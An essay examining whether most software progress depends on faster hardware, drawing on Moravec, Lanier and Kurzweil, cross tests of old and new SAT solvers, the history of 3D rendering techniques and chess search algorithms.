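# Does faster hardware produce better software? The case that most software gains are hardware-enabled

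## The claim and how it can be tested

Hardware and software have both improved enormously since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. The improvement in hardware is easy to track. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. The doubling time later settled at about two years, but the growth continued for decades and became known as Moore's law.

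Software has no comparable yardstick. A program of 2020 does far more than a program of 1980, but two things happened in between: people wrote better programs, and the machines that ran them became many thousands of times faster. Some of the credit belongs to better algorithms, an algorithm being a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, considered apart from the machine that runs it. Some belongs to compute, the amount of calculation that a program uses or has available. (Researchers often count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.)

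A software gain means better results from the same hardware, or the same results from less hardware. The claim is that most software gains are hardware-enabled, meaning that without earlier growth in compute, nobody would have found them or they would not have been worthwhile. If so, software progress should slow when hardware progress slows, and extra researchers cannot fully make up for the missing compute. Otherwise, good ideas alone can produce a lot of progress.

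The argument for the claim has three steps:

1. The core ideas behind much modern software are old, often decades older than the products that made them familiar.
2. What changed in the meantime is the speed, and the price, at which machines run those ideas.
3. Growth in compute therefore shows up as faster calculation, and seldom as new principles of software.

Examples of old ideas are easy to find. Alan Turing devised a chess program before he had a machine that could run it, and worked through its moves with pencil and paper. But it is hard to decide what counts as one idea. Much of computing looks old when described in terms as broad as "search through the possible moves" or "adjust the numbers until the outputs match the examples", yet most of any modern program is recent if the description includes its data structures and tuning tricks. Dates alone don't show how much those recent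 refinements are worth, so someone has to measure their effect on a given machine.

As hardware got faster, more people also wrote programs, networks connected computers, and stores of digital data grew. Cheap hardware contributed to all of these changes, so a determined defender of the argument can credit hardware with almost any software gain. The definition above guards against that by counting a gain as hardware-enabled only if it would not have come, or would not have been worth having, on the older machines.

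Faster calculation can matter a great deal without any new principle. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2005), described two possible results of a thousandfold speed-up. Computers might go on doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, or they might take over more and more activities from older technology, as they had already done with photography and music. One reader replied that the research prototypes of the 1970s and 1980s were "now working much faster, more reliably and with somewhat greater scope", but that little else was new.

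### Moravec, Lanier and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs improve at the rate that AI researchers get faster machines. His evidence begins with computer vision, with computer speed measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). One MIPS is enough to follow a white line, 10 to track complex grey patches, and 100 to follow a moderately unpredictable road. Programs that read printed text fitted the same pattern. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, and they relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples came after computers passed 100 MIPS.

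That last detail is evidence both for and against Moravec's argument. The better text readers did have to wait for faster machines, as the argument requires. But they replaced hand-coding with learning rather than running the old method faster.

Moravec's most interesting evidence resembles a natural experiment. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew 100,000-fold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Funding was tight and research groups multiplied, so as hardware improved, laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. They went from a $100,000 minicomputer in the early 1980s to a $10,000 workstation, both running at about 1 MIPS. According to Moravec, the field made little progress in those thirty years. After 1990 the power per researcher doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs for speech, translation and cross-country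 driving began to work. Computer chess was an exception because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines, and over forty years chess programs went from atrocious play to beating the world champion.

Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had come to this view in the early 1970s, when he found that a mainframe was far too slow for even basic stereoscopic vision. But his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the theory was missing. McCarthy joked that supplying it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

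The economist Robin Hanson criticized the paper in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that the fields where progress had followed machine speed (chess, image analysis, voice and handwriting recognition) were the ones many AI researchers had avoided because they thought speed was the limit there. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. A correlation in speed-limited fields is therefore poor evidence about the others. Moravec answered that the researchers had misjudged their own problems, since most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and enormous knowledge. He may be right, but he concedes that speed alone would not be enough.

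Hanson also asked whose computing power determines how fast AI progresses. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec tested this with a toy model in which the price of computing halves every year and the total budget stays fixed. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations have enough compute for human-level AI in year 20. With 125 researchers, each has eight times as much compute, and the date moves to year 17. With ten, it moves to year 14. Moravec did not believe that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time, because many contributions depend on luck, and luck "depends on having enough lottery tickets".

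This claim is considerably weaker than the slogan that hardware sets the pace. In the revised picture, people and machines together produce trials, some of which succeed. Moravec still thought computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances". Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula for the rate of successful trials given the number of researchers and the speed of their machines.

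Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, attacked the belief that Moore's law would speed up improvements in the quality of information systems as well as growth in their quantity. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published on the website Edge in September 2000, he called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that programmers did not seem to write much better software as computers got much faster. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. The job had taken about an hour ten years earlier, but it ran overnight on a far faster laptop.

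Lanier gave several reasons. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of disk connections. Large programs accumulate old code that fits badly with the new, and hurried programmers leave problems for their successors. The laptop example does not show that the indexing software had got worse, because the newer machine also had much more to index. Lanier admitted that he was being a little unfair, and that speech recognition and translation had improved.

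Lanier and Moravec agreed more about the facts than about their implications. Neither saw a steady acceleration in software ideas. Moravec expected hardware to bring the results with a feasible amount of trial and error, while Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun software's difficulties "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a target of the manifesto, rejected the premise that software had stood still. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He thought programs felt slow because users kept demanding more functions, which kept software at the limit of what the hardware allowed. He compared a speech recognition package from 1985 with one from 2001. The price had fallen from $5,000 to $50, the vocabulary had grown from 1,000 to 100,000 words, and the training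 required of the user had dropped from three hours to five minutes. Only the newer package could handle continuous speech. He also estimated that software development productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year.

The speech packages are good evidence of a large total improvement, but they can't be used to identify its causes because both the software and the computers running it had changed. The six-year figure is Kurzweil's own estimate, based on his experience managing programmers, and it concerns the labour of writing software. A team can become far more productive without its programs using a given machine any better.

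In an online discussion in September 2010, one participant posed a thought experiment. Suppose a miracle in 1970 had made computers as cheap, powerful, compact and easily networked as those of 2010. What software of 2010 would people in that world still have lacked by 1980? The participant suspected very little, because they could not think of an invention that came long after the hardware it needed had become cheap.

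If that suspicion is right, hardware is close to sufficient, because people who had the machines would produce the programs with a decade of ordinary effort. Testing whether hardware was necessary would require a different world, in which hardware stayed at its 1970 level while research continued for forty years. Hardware can be necessary without being sufficient, since a method may be useless on slow machines and still take thirty years of hard thought to develop once fast ones exist. Calling a gain "hardware-enabled" means only that the hardware was necessary for it.

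### Three ways in which hardware enables a software gain

People given modern computers in 1970 could have used them for run-time compute or development compute. Run-time compute is what a finished program uses to do its job. Development compute is what people use beforehand to invent, test, tune or train the program. Moravec had already noticed how much the two can differ. Developers trained the speech programs of the 1990s over months or years, and every customer then received a copy that was already trained. He expected factories to train robots on computers a thousand times more powerful than any a robot could carry.

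Development compute also includes failed experiments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, the production of artificial training data and other research.

Hardware can enable a software gain in three ways, all of which Hanson mentioned in a later blog post, *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*.

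**Better hardware makes a known idea practical to run.** The telephone systems that began to understand callers' speech around 2005 are a likely case. According to the same reader of John Q's blog, researchers had demonstrated much of the technology twenty years earlier, but it would have needed hundreds of megabytes of memory. The limit was run-time compute. If hardware stopped improving, gains of this type would stop too, however many good ideas remained unused.

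**More computing power for experiments helps people find new ideas.** Moravec described the good ideas in computer chess as the ones that survived trial and error among a larger number of candidates. With more compute for development, programmers can try more candidates. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research group Forethought, makes the same assumption in its model of AI progress, where software improves through two inputs, intellectual labour and compute for experiments. The search may produce a small, efficient program that would have run well on the old machine if anyone had known how to write it.

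**A new method helps only at large scale.** Suppose an old algorithm needs *n*² steps to handle *n* items and a new one needs 100*n*. For 50 items, the old algorithm takes 2,500 steps and the new one takes 5,000. For 1,000 items the new algorithm is 10 times faster, and for 100,000 items it is 1,000 times faster. A user whose machine can handle only 50 items has no reason to adopt the new algorithm, and may have no reason to look for it.

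The size of a software gain depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured and on the reference algorithm, the older method used as the baseline. In AI, the usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's result. A gain is scale-dependent if this factor changes with the amount of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the newer Transformer. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3×10^16 FLOP. These training runs are small by modern standards, and it is uncertain whether the advantage keeps growing at the same rate in much larger ones.

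### The cross test

The most direct way to separate the two contributions is a cross test, in which someone runs old and new software on both old and new machines. Take an invented example with one fixed task:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old software | 1,000 seconds | 10 seconds |
| New software | 100 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

From the top left corner to the bottom right, the time falls from 1,000 seconds to 0.1, a total gain of 10,000-fold. New software alone, on the old machine, gives a gain of 10. New hardware alone, with the old software, gives a gain of 100. Multiplied together these make 1,000, which leaves a factor of 10 unexplained. That factor is the interaction, the part of the total that appears only when new software and new hardware come together:

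total gain = software gain × hardware gain × interaction

10,000 = 10 × 100 × 10

Because the gains multiply, we can count them in powers of ten. They total four powers of ten, with one from software alone, two from hardware alone and one from the interaction between them. Software's share is therefore a quarter if we measure its gain on the old machine. We can equally well measure it on the new machine, where the new software cuts the time from 10 seconds to 0.1. That is a gain of 100, or two of the four powers of ten, so software's share is half.

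Both figures are correct. A quarter is the gain from running the new program on the old machine, and half is the loss from running the old program on the new machine. Dividing the interaction evenly, which would give software three eighths, is a bookkeeping convention that no measurement supports. Anyone who quotes a single percentage for software's share has chosen a starting point, whether or not they realize it.

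Many published comparisons do not measure the interaction. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites a study of programs for mixed-integer linear programming, a type of optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The study found a 50-fold gain from algorithms over about two decades. Multiplying this by a 20-fold gain from hardware gives a total gain of 1,000-fold, which assumes that the interaction is exactly 1.

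Assuming an interaction of 1 is sometimes legitimate. If the new machine only performs the same steps faster, every program speeds up by the same factor, and the interaction on a fixed task must be 1. It departs from 1 when the machines differ in more than speed, for instance when the new program relies on a large table that does not fit in the old machine's memory. It can also depart from 1 when the test measures how large a problem a program can solve in a given time, because a better algorithm's advantage often grows with the size of the problem. It can fall below 1 if a clever program mainly worked around a shortage that new hardware has removed.

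*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports a real cross test based on Sebastian Stiller's thought experiment about optimisation programs. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. The experimenters ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 one. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one.

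Recovering the old solvers took a good deal of work. The source code of one seemed to be lost, another would not run on any recent operating system, and several needed repairs before they would compile with a modern compiler. The test problems also had to be chosen carefully, so that the old solvers and the old machine could handle them but they were not trivial for the new solvers.

Fichte and colleagues left out parallel solvers because the old hardware did not support wide parallel computing. They also left out some recent collections of problems because many of the problems were too big to run on the 1999 machine. These are the cases where combining new software with new hardware would probably help most. A cross test can only compare tasks that the old machine can run, so it tends to understate gains that depend on scale.

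The cross test also does not account for development compute. Suppose a new solver runs well on a 1999 computer, but its inventors found it by testing thousands of variants on a 2019 cluster. The cross test would count the whole gain as a software gain, even though the solver might not exist without the cluster. To detect this kind of help, one has to look at when the idea first appeared, what machines its inventors used, and whether programs for the same task keep improving when everyone's hardware stays the same.

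## 3D graphics

Computer graphics supports the claim better than any other example. Pictures in films and games look far better than they did in the 1970s, but researchers published many of the main ideas between 1968 and 1986, when a large computer could take hours to produce one picture.

Rendering computes a flat picture from a description of the shapes and materials of the objects in a scene, the lamps, and the position of the viewer. The picture is a grid of dots called pixels, each with an amount of red, green and blue. *An Expandable Multiprocessor Architecture for Video Graphics* (Fuchs and Johnson, 1979) points out that a television picture has about 300,000 pixels, so a moving one needs 900,000 values thirty times a second. For each pixel, the program has to find which surface the viewer sees and how much light that surface sends towards the viewer.

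### The depth buffer

Programs usually describe objects as polygons, which are flat faces with straight edges. Some polygons hide others, and the program can use a depth buffer to determine which surface is visible at each pixel. The depth buffer is a table that stores, for each pixel, the distance to the nearest surface found so far. The program takes the polygons one at a time, in any order. At each pixel that a polygon covers, the program compares the polygon's distance with the one in the table. It stores the new distance and paints the pixel in the polygon's colour only if the polygon is nearer.

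Ohio State University's *Graphics Hardware Advancements* credits the idea to Edwin Catmull in 1974. His doctoral thesis that year, *A subdivision algorithm for computer display of curved surfaces*, was about drawing curved shapes by cutting them into ever smaller patches until each was the size of a pixel.

Also in 1974, Sutherland, Sproull and Schumacker, in *A Characterization of Ten Hidden-Surface Algorithms*, compared ways of finding visible surfaces. They mentioned the depth buffer in an appendix, for cases where "a large memory is available". They also estimated how much computation each method would need for three imaginary scenes, counting a simple step such as comparing two numbers as one unit. The table gives some of their estimates in millions of units, with the older methods named after their inventors.

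| Method | 100 faces | 2,500 faces | 60,000 faces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Roberts | 2.4 | 510 | 31,000 |
| Newell and colleagues | 0.14 | 1.4 | 71 |
| Watkins | 0.47 | 3 | 64 |
| Romney and colleagues | 0.77 | 2.9 | 14 |
| Depth buffer | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The depth buffer takes the same amount of work on every scene because the number of polygons hardly matters. The picture has 250,000 pixels, about three surfaces lie behind each one, and each comparison takes about 10 units of work. The depth buffer needs 16 times as much work as Watkins's method on the smallest scene and about a ninth as much on the largest, so its advantage depends on the size of the scene. Sutherland, Sproull and Schumacker trusted these rough estimates only for differences of a hundredfold or more, so the ranking on the largest scene is uncertain. Even so, they did not name the depth buffer among the methods still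 "in contention" for that scene.

Their cost units left out memory, which was the main obstacle. A depth buffer of 512 by 512 points, at two bytes per point, needs 524,288 bytes, or half a megabyte. Magnetic core memory cost about a cent per bit in 1974, so the buffer would have cost about $42,000. By January 1977 a 16-kilobyte memory card sold for $529, according to *Processor Technology Advert*, a web page about old computer advertisements. The buffer needed 32 of those cards, which would have cost about $17,000. In 2023 a four-gigabyte memory stick cost £12, or about 0.15 pence per half megabyte.

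Fuchs and Johnson wrote in 1979 that programmers seldom used the depth buffer. Few systems had enough memory for it, and it wastes work on surfaces that turn out to be hidden. But with an average of three surfaces behind each pixel, it does at most about three times the necessary work, and they thought cheap chips had made that acceptable. At the time, systems that drew realistic scenes in real time cost $500,000 or more, and most buyers used them to train pilots.

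Depth buffers reached home machines about twenty years after Catmull's thesis. Sony's PlayStation of 1994 had none, but the Nintendo 64 of 1996 did. This history fits the claim well. Depth buffering was simple enough to explain in a paragraph, and it became standard when memory became cheap. It also replaced cleverer sorting methods from the early 1970s. Much of their ingenuity went into avoiding the need for a large memory, which mattered less once large memories were common.

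### Ray tracing

A depth buffer finds the visible surface but not what that surface reflects or whether it lies in shadow. Ray tracing can determine both. The program follows a line from the viewer's eye through each pixel until it hits something. Whitted (1980) acknowledged in *An Improved Illumination Model for Shaded Display* that Arthur Appel had suggested this in 1968 and that a company called MAGI had used it.

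Whitted's contribution was to continue after the first hit. From the point where a ray lands, his program sends one new ray towards each lamp, one in the mirror direction and, if the object is transparent, one through it. If something blocks a ray to a lamp, the point is in shadow. Each reflected or transmitted ray can land on another surface and send out more rays. The brightness of a point is then

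brightness = background light + direct light from lamps + *k*<sub>s</sub>*S* + *k*<sub>t</sub>*T*

where *S* is the light arriving along the mirror direction, *T* is the light arriving through the object, and the two factors *k* describe how shiny and how transparent the material is. To find *S* and *T*, the program applies the same formula at the next surface.

Whitted's three pictures took 44, 74 and 122 minutes to render at 640 by 480 pixels on a VAX-11/780, a popular research computer. In Techgage's interview *The Path To Real-Time Ray Tracing*, he calculated that the 74-minute picture took about a seventieth of a second per pixel, or about 14,000 instructions on a machine advertised at 1 MIPS. He also recalled that his program had wasted about a quarter of its time converting numbers between two formats, so removing that waste would have made it about a third faster on the same VAX.

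Real lamps have a size, so their shadows have soft edges. He left these out because he considered the computation "overwhelming". He could imitate blurry reflections by randomly tilting the surface, but this took so much extra computation that he avoided it whenever possible. In 1984 Robert Cook, Thomas Porter and Loren Carpenter produced both effects by choosing the directions of the rays at random. In *The Rendering Equation*, Kajiya (1986) identified random sampling as the innovation that made their method possible. Hardware had improved by only a small factor in four years, so this idea contributed more to these effects than faster machines did.

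The VAX took 74 minutes to draw the picture, so a computer would have to be about 133,000 times faster to draw it thirty times a second. That takes 17 doublings in speed, or 34 years at two years per doubling, so hardware alone could have made Whitted's method run in real time by about 2014. Around the picture's fortieth anniversary, Real-Time Rendering's *About that glass ball…* described a real-time version that comes as a sample program with OptiX, Nvidia's ray-tracing software. In 2018, Nvidia had introduced graphics cards with special circuits for finding where rays hit objects.

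### The rendering equation and path tracing

Whitted's method still omits most indirect light, such as the glow that a red carpet casts on a white wall. James Kajiya wrote down an equation that includes it:

*I*(*x*, *x′*) = *g*(*x*, *x′*) [ *e*(*x*, *x′*) + ∫ *ρ*(*x*, *x′*, *x″*) *I*(*x′*, *x″*) d*x″* ]

Here *I*(*x*, *x′*) is the light travelling from point *x′* to point *x*. The factor *g* is zero if something blocks the path between the two points, and otherwise depends on the distance between them. The term *e* is the light that *x′* itself emits. The integral adds up the light that reaches *x′* from every other point *x″*, weighted by the fraction *ρ* that bounces on towards *x*.

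Since *I* appears on both sides, one can substitute the equation into itself repeatedly to get a sum of light that arrives directly, light that has bounced once, light that has bounced twice, and so on. Kajiya showed that earlier methods compute parts of this sum. The standard method of the 1970s counted one bounce and ignored shadows. Whitted's method followed many bounces, but only for mirrors and transparent objects.

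Kajiya called the idea "hardly new", because engineers who studied heat radiation already used such equations. His way of solving the equation, which estimates the sum from random samples, was also old and went back to the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. In Kajiya's version, called path tracing, the program follows one randomly chosen ray at each surface instead of all the branches, then averages many such paths for each pixel.

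Kajiya rendered a 256-by-256-pixel picture with 40 paths per pixel, which took 533 minutes on an IBM 4341. Ordinary ray tracing of the same scene took 401 minutes. A larger picture took 1,221 minutes, over 20 hours, on an IBM 3081. *Physically Based Rendering* puts the launch price of an IBM 4341 at about $280,000, and Kajiya thanked IBM for donating large amounts of computer time. So he needed unusual hardware even to demonstrate path tracing, although not to think of it.

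Path tracing was also partly a way to reduce computation. A tree of rays has many more branches after several bounces than after the first, even though the late bounces contribute least to the noise in the picture. Following a single path takes the same amount of computation at each bounce. For scenes with a lot of reflection, Kajiya found that following single paths made ordinary ray tracing much faster "for very little programming work".

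Each path gives a random estimate of a pixel's brightness, so neighbouring pixels have different errors and the picture looks grainy. If one path has a typical error of σ, the average of *n* independent paths has a typical error of σ/√*n*. Halving this noise therefore takes four times as many paths, or four years of hardware progress if computing power doubles every two years. Going from 40 paths per pixel to 40,000 takes 1,000 times as much computing, or about twenty years of progress at that rate, but cuts the noise only about 32-fold.

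Kajiya's IBM 4341 traced about 82 paths per second. Rendering his small picture thirty times a second would require a machine 960,000 times faster. That is 20 doublings, which at one every two years would take forty years, until 2026. A modern game's picture is much larger, typically 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Tracing forty paths per pixel at thirty pictures a second would require about 2.5 billion paths per second, 30 million times Kajiya's rate, and would still leave visible noise.

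### Blinn's law

Jim Blinn, who made computer animations of space missions, observed in the 1980s that "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant", which is known as Blinn's law. As *Physically Based Rendering* explains, a film has a fixed number of frames and a deadline, which together set the time available for each frame. When computers get faster, artists add detail and better lighting until they have used up that time again. Kurzweil made the same observation more generally when he answered Lanier that users' demands keep software at the limit of the hardware.

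*Rendering Frames at Pixar*, a blog post by mastermaq that quotes figures from another blog, says an average frame of *Toy Story* took two hours to render in 1995, while an average frame of *Cars* took 15 hours ten years later, even though computing power had increased 300-fold. *The Future*, a chapter of a graphics textbook, gives an average of 6.5 hours for *Ratatouille*, Pixar's next film after *Cars*. Rendering time varied between films, but it did not fall in line with the cost of computing.

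Artists did not choose indirect light at first. Film studios in the 1980s processed scenes piece by piece, because almost any interesting scene was too large for a computer's memory. Ray tracing needs the whole scene in memory, since a ray can hit any part of it. *Physically Based Rendering* describes this memory limit as more important than the shortage of processing power. It also reports that many film-makers did not want physically accurate light, because they liked being able to cheat.

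The change took about twenty years. *Bunny*, a short film by Blue Sky Studios in 1998, used random sampling for indirect light. In 2001 Marcos Fajardo showed detailed scenes with indirect light that his program Arnold had rendered in tens of minutes. Pixar later rebuilt its own renderer around ray tracing. Part of the benefit was that computing saved skilled labour, because artists no longer had to adjust the settings for each shadow by hand and could control quality mainly by choosing the number of samples per pixel.

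Blinn's law applies equally to faster hardware and faster software, so it doesn't prove that hardware brought the improvement. A renderer that runs twice as fast also lets artists add detail until the time is used up. *The Workflow Scale*, an essay on computer animation, argues that modest speed-ups of any kind are "merely consumed by Blinn's Law". We therefore can't tell from a constant rendering time how much of the extra detail came from better programs.

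Blinn's law does show that demand for computing in graphics has been very hard to satisfy. Asked whether his law had a limit, Blinn replied, "Well, of course, but you and I won't find it." Tim Sweeney, the founder of the games company Epic Games, said in ACM SIGGRAPH's *Do We Have Enough Shaders?* that the speed of shaders, the small processors on a graphics chip, still limits many aspects of rendering. Jon Peddie Research estimates that the number of shaders on a chip doubled about every two years for 25 years, which would be a nearly 6,000-fold increase.

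### Better algorithms for tracing light

Programmers also greatly reduced the computation needed to produce a given picture, so graphics did not advance only by running early ideas on faster machines.

**Trees for finding ray hits.** Whitted's program spent 75 percent of its time finding where rays hit surfaces in simple scenes, and over 95 percent in complex ones. He saved some of this work by putting each object inside an imaginary sphere. If a ray missed the sphere, the program could skip the object. A tree extends this to groups of objects. One large box holds the entire scene, two smaller boxes each hold half of it, and so on down to single objects. If a ray misses a box, the program can skip everything inside.

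For a million triangles, the simple method needs a million tests per ray. Twenty levels of halving can separate them, so a good tree may need only a few dozen tests. With ten objects, the tree saves almost nothing. It is another gain that depends on scale, which hardware limits. A triangle's three corners take up about 36 bytes, so a million triangles need 36 megabytes, which would have cost over a million dollars at the 1977 price of memory cards. The principle was old, however, as Whitted's spheres resembled a technique that James Clark had published in a 1976 paper on hierarchical models of scenes.

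In 2001 Ingo Wald, Philipp Slusallek and Carsten Benthin described a ray tracer that *Physically Based Rendering* calls much more efficient than earlier ones. It traced four neighbouring rays together, using instructions that Intel had added to its processors in 1999. That part of the gain would have disappeared on an older processor, because it depended on new software using a specific hardware feature and not only on faster calculation.

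**Importance sampling** sends more samples where more light is likely to come from, and gives each one less weight in the average. Suppose a dark room has one small window that covers a hundredth of the directions around some point. Rays sent evenly in all directions reach the window about once in a hundred tries, and it takes about 10,000 of them to get the brightness right to within 10 percent. If the program aims at the window and divides the result by 100, one unblocked ray is enough. Real scenes are harder because the program starts without full information about where the light comes from.

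Kajiya aimed some of his rays at the light sources, but he had not yet used importance sampling to choose the directions in which light bounced. He expected it to reduce the noise considerably and called it simple to program. It would have run on his IBM 4341, so it did not depend on later hardware. Eric Veach's 1997 dissertation added ways to combine several sampling strategies and to build paths from both the light source and the viewer. *Physically Based Rendering* calls these improvements critical to the adoption of path tracing. This is expert opinion, not a measurement of how much they contributed, but it contradicts the idea that path tracing only had to wait for faster hardware.

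The advantage of some sampling methods over simple random sampling grows with the number of samples. Kajiya cited a method whose variance, the square of the typical error, falls as 1/*n*² for two-dimensional problems, compared with 1/*n* for simple random sampling. Ignoring constants, 10 samples with this method are as accurate as 100 simple random samples, a compute-equivalent gain of 10, and 1,000 are as accurate as a million, a gain of 1,000. The advantage is smaller in two dimensions than in one, and each bounce adds dimensions to a light path, so these factors do not carry over to whole pictures.

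Neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface, and so do successive frames of a game. ReSTIR, a family of methods that began in 2020, therefore reuses light samples between pixels and frames (see the encyclopedia article *Path tracing*). For each pixel, the program keeps a promising light sample and a record of how many candidates it compared to find it. It then combines these with the samples and records from nearby pixels and the previous frame. If the program examines 32 candidates for every pixel and combines each pixel's results with those of five neighbours, each pixel benefits from 192 candidates with little extra computation, and from more as the frames go by. For direct light in scenes with very many lamps, its inventors reported that ReSTIR reached the same error 6 to 60 times faster than the best earlier methods.

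The statistical technique for keeping one item from a long stream is decades older than ReSTIR, but using it this way was new. Discovering this use did not require an enormous computer. In a game, however, reuse between frames works best when they follow one another quickly, because frames further apart in time have less in common. A machine that takes hours to render each frame would have no recent frame to reuse.

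### Denoising and neural rendering

A denoiser removes grain by comparing each pixel with its surroundings. Noise falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so a filter that cuts noise tenfold has the same effect as taking a hundred times as many samples, provided that it does not also remove real detail. Averaging neighbouring pixels is an old idea, but many modern denoisers use neural networks, which are programs that learn from pairs of noisy and clean pictures. Producing the clean pictures and training the network takes a lot of development compute.

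Neural upscaling works in a similar way. The graphics card renders a smaller picture, and a network fills in the missing pixels using its training and earlier frames. Some systems also generate whole frames. Nvidia's DLSS 4, released in 2025, can add three generated frames for each rendered one. If the card renders only a quarter of the pixels in each rendered frame, conventional rendering produces one sixteenth of the pixels the player sees. The difference in frame rate with and without such a system is a poor measure of software gains unless the pictures are equally good, and generated frames do not make a game respond sooner to the player.

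*Cyberpunk 2077* gained a path-traced mode in 2023, and by 2025 several other big-budget games had one. They trace only a few paths per pixel, even on expensive graphics cards. Hardware had not reached the earlier calculation's 2.5 billion paths per second in any practical game, so software made up the difference with denoising and other shortcuts that made the result presentable.

Radiance fields are a larger departure from the ideas of 1986. A program starts from photographs of a real place, rather than from polygons and lamps, and adjusts a model of the place until it reproduces the photographs. Ben Mildenhall and colleagues introduced neural radiance fields in 2020. Their network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the program evaluates the network at many points along a ray and adds up the results, using an equation that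 Kajiya and Brian Von Herzen had brought to graphics in 1984.

The original neural radiance field (NeRF) method, published in 2020, took about 30 seconds to draw each picture on a powerful graphics card. In 2023 Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues replaced its neural network with millions of small fuzzy blobs, a method called Gaussian splatting, and drew at least 30 pictures per second at higher resolution. That is about a 900-fold gain in three years, and although the newer method ran on a somewhat faster card, the card was far less than 900 times faster.

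Gaussian splatting is good evidence for both sides of the argument. The speed-up came overwhelmingly from a better representation of the scene, and drawing blobs in order of depth resembles methods from the early 1970s. But the program has to adjust millions of blobs to fit the photographs, using modern graphics chips. The same researchers could have written down the method in 1990, but they could hardly have tested it on a detailed scene with the machines of the time.

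### Old machines with new programs

A game console usually keeps the same chips for years, so its games offer a rough test of how much software can improve on fixed hardware. Late games often look much better than the first ones, partly because programmers learn how to use an unfamiliar machine and partly because of new algorithms. In 2009 Alexander Reshetov of Intel published a way to smooth jagged edges by finding them in the finished picture. *God of War III* used it a year later on the PlayStation 3, a console from 2006. It ran on the console's main processor, which left the graphics chip free for other work. The PlayStation 3 could have run the same method at its launch.

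Such progress is hard to quantify. Later games tend to have bigger budgets and more artists, so a game may look better only because its art is better.

Demos, short programs that hobbyists write to show off their skill, cover a much longer period. In 2015 a demo called *8088 MPH* displayed about 1,000 colours on the original IBM PC of 1981, whose colour graphics card officially offered 16. The programmers exploited the way the card encoded colour for a television-type screen. The machine had been capable of this for 34 years, so users needed no better hardware to run the demo. However, demo programmers often write their code and prepare their images on modern computers, and this development compute may account for some of what they now get out of old machines.

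The graphics evidence covers only two of the four combinations in a full cross test. Whitted's and Kajiya's run times are for old software on old hardware, while OptiX and modern games are new software on new hardware. Testing the other two would mean running Whitted's original program on a current computer and fitting a current renderer into the memory of a VAX, then comparing the times needed to reach the same picture quality. Kajiya's picture still shows how much the hardware mattered. If better algorithms had made his program a thousand times faster, the IBM 4341 would still have needed 32 seconds to draw it.

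## Chess programs

Chess programs have ratings, while graphics has no agreed measure of quality. Many old chess programs also still run on modern computers, so testers can get much closer to a full cross test than they can in graphics.

### How a program chooses a move

Turing and the economist David Champernowne devised Turochamp, a pencil-and-paper chess program, in 1948. It considered every legal move and every reply, followed some lines further, and scored each position it reached. Turing tried to write it out for the Ferranti Mark 1 computer in 1951 but never finished. He used the paper version to play the computer scientist Alick Glennie in 1952.

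Most modern programs still combine a search with an evaluation function. The search follows possible sequences of moves, and the evaluation function scores the positions where those sequences end, for instance by counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9 and adjusting for king safety. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each player chooses the best available move.

A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million ways to play the next four half-moves (two by each player). Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip most of these without changing the result. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead at worst. It then tries move B and finds that the opponent's first reply wins the program's queen. It can reject B without examining the other 34 replies, because B is already worse than A.

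With *b* legal moves in each position, a full search *d* half-moves deep scores *b*<sup>*d*</sup> final positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta scores only 2*b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> − 1 of them when *d* is even.

| Depth in half-moves | Full search | Alpha-beta at its best | Saving |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 18-fold |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 613-fold |
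| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 3 million | 750,000-fold |

This is a very large, scale-dependent gain. Real programs save less because they have to guess which move is best. For example, they try captures early and use the results of shallower searches to order the moves. With the worst possible ordering, alpha-beta saves nothing.

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, proposed alpha-beta in 1956 to Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program at IBM, but Bernstein was not convinced. McCarthy's students at MIT used it a few years later in a program that took five to twenty minutes per move on an IBM 7090. So alpha-beta fits the pattern of an old idea that needed faster machines.

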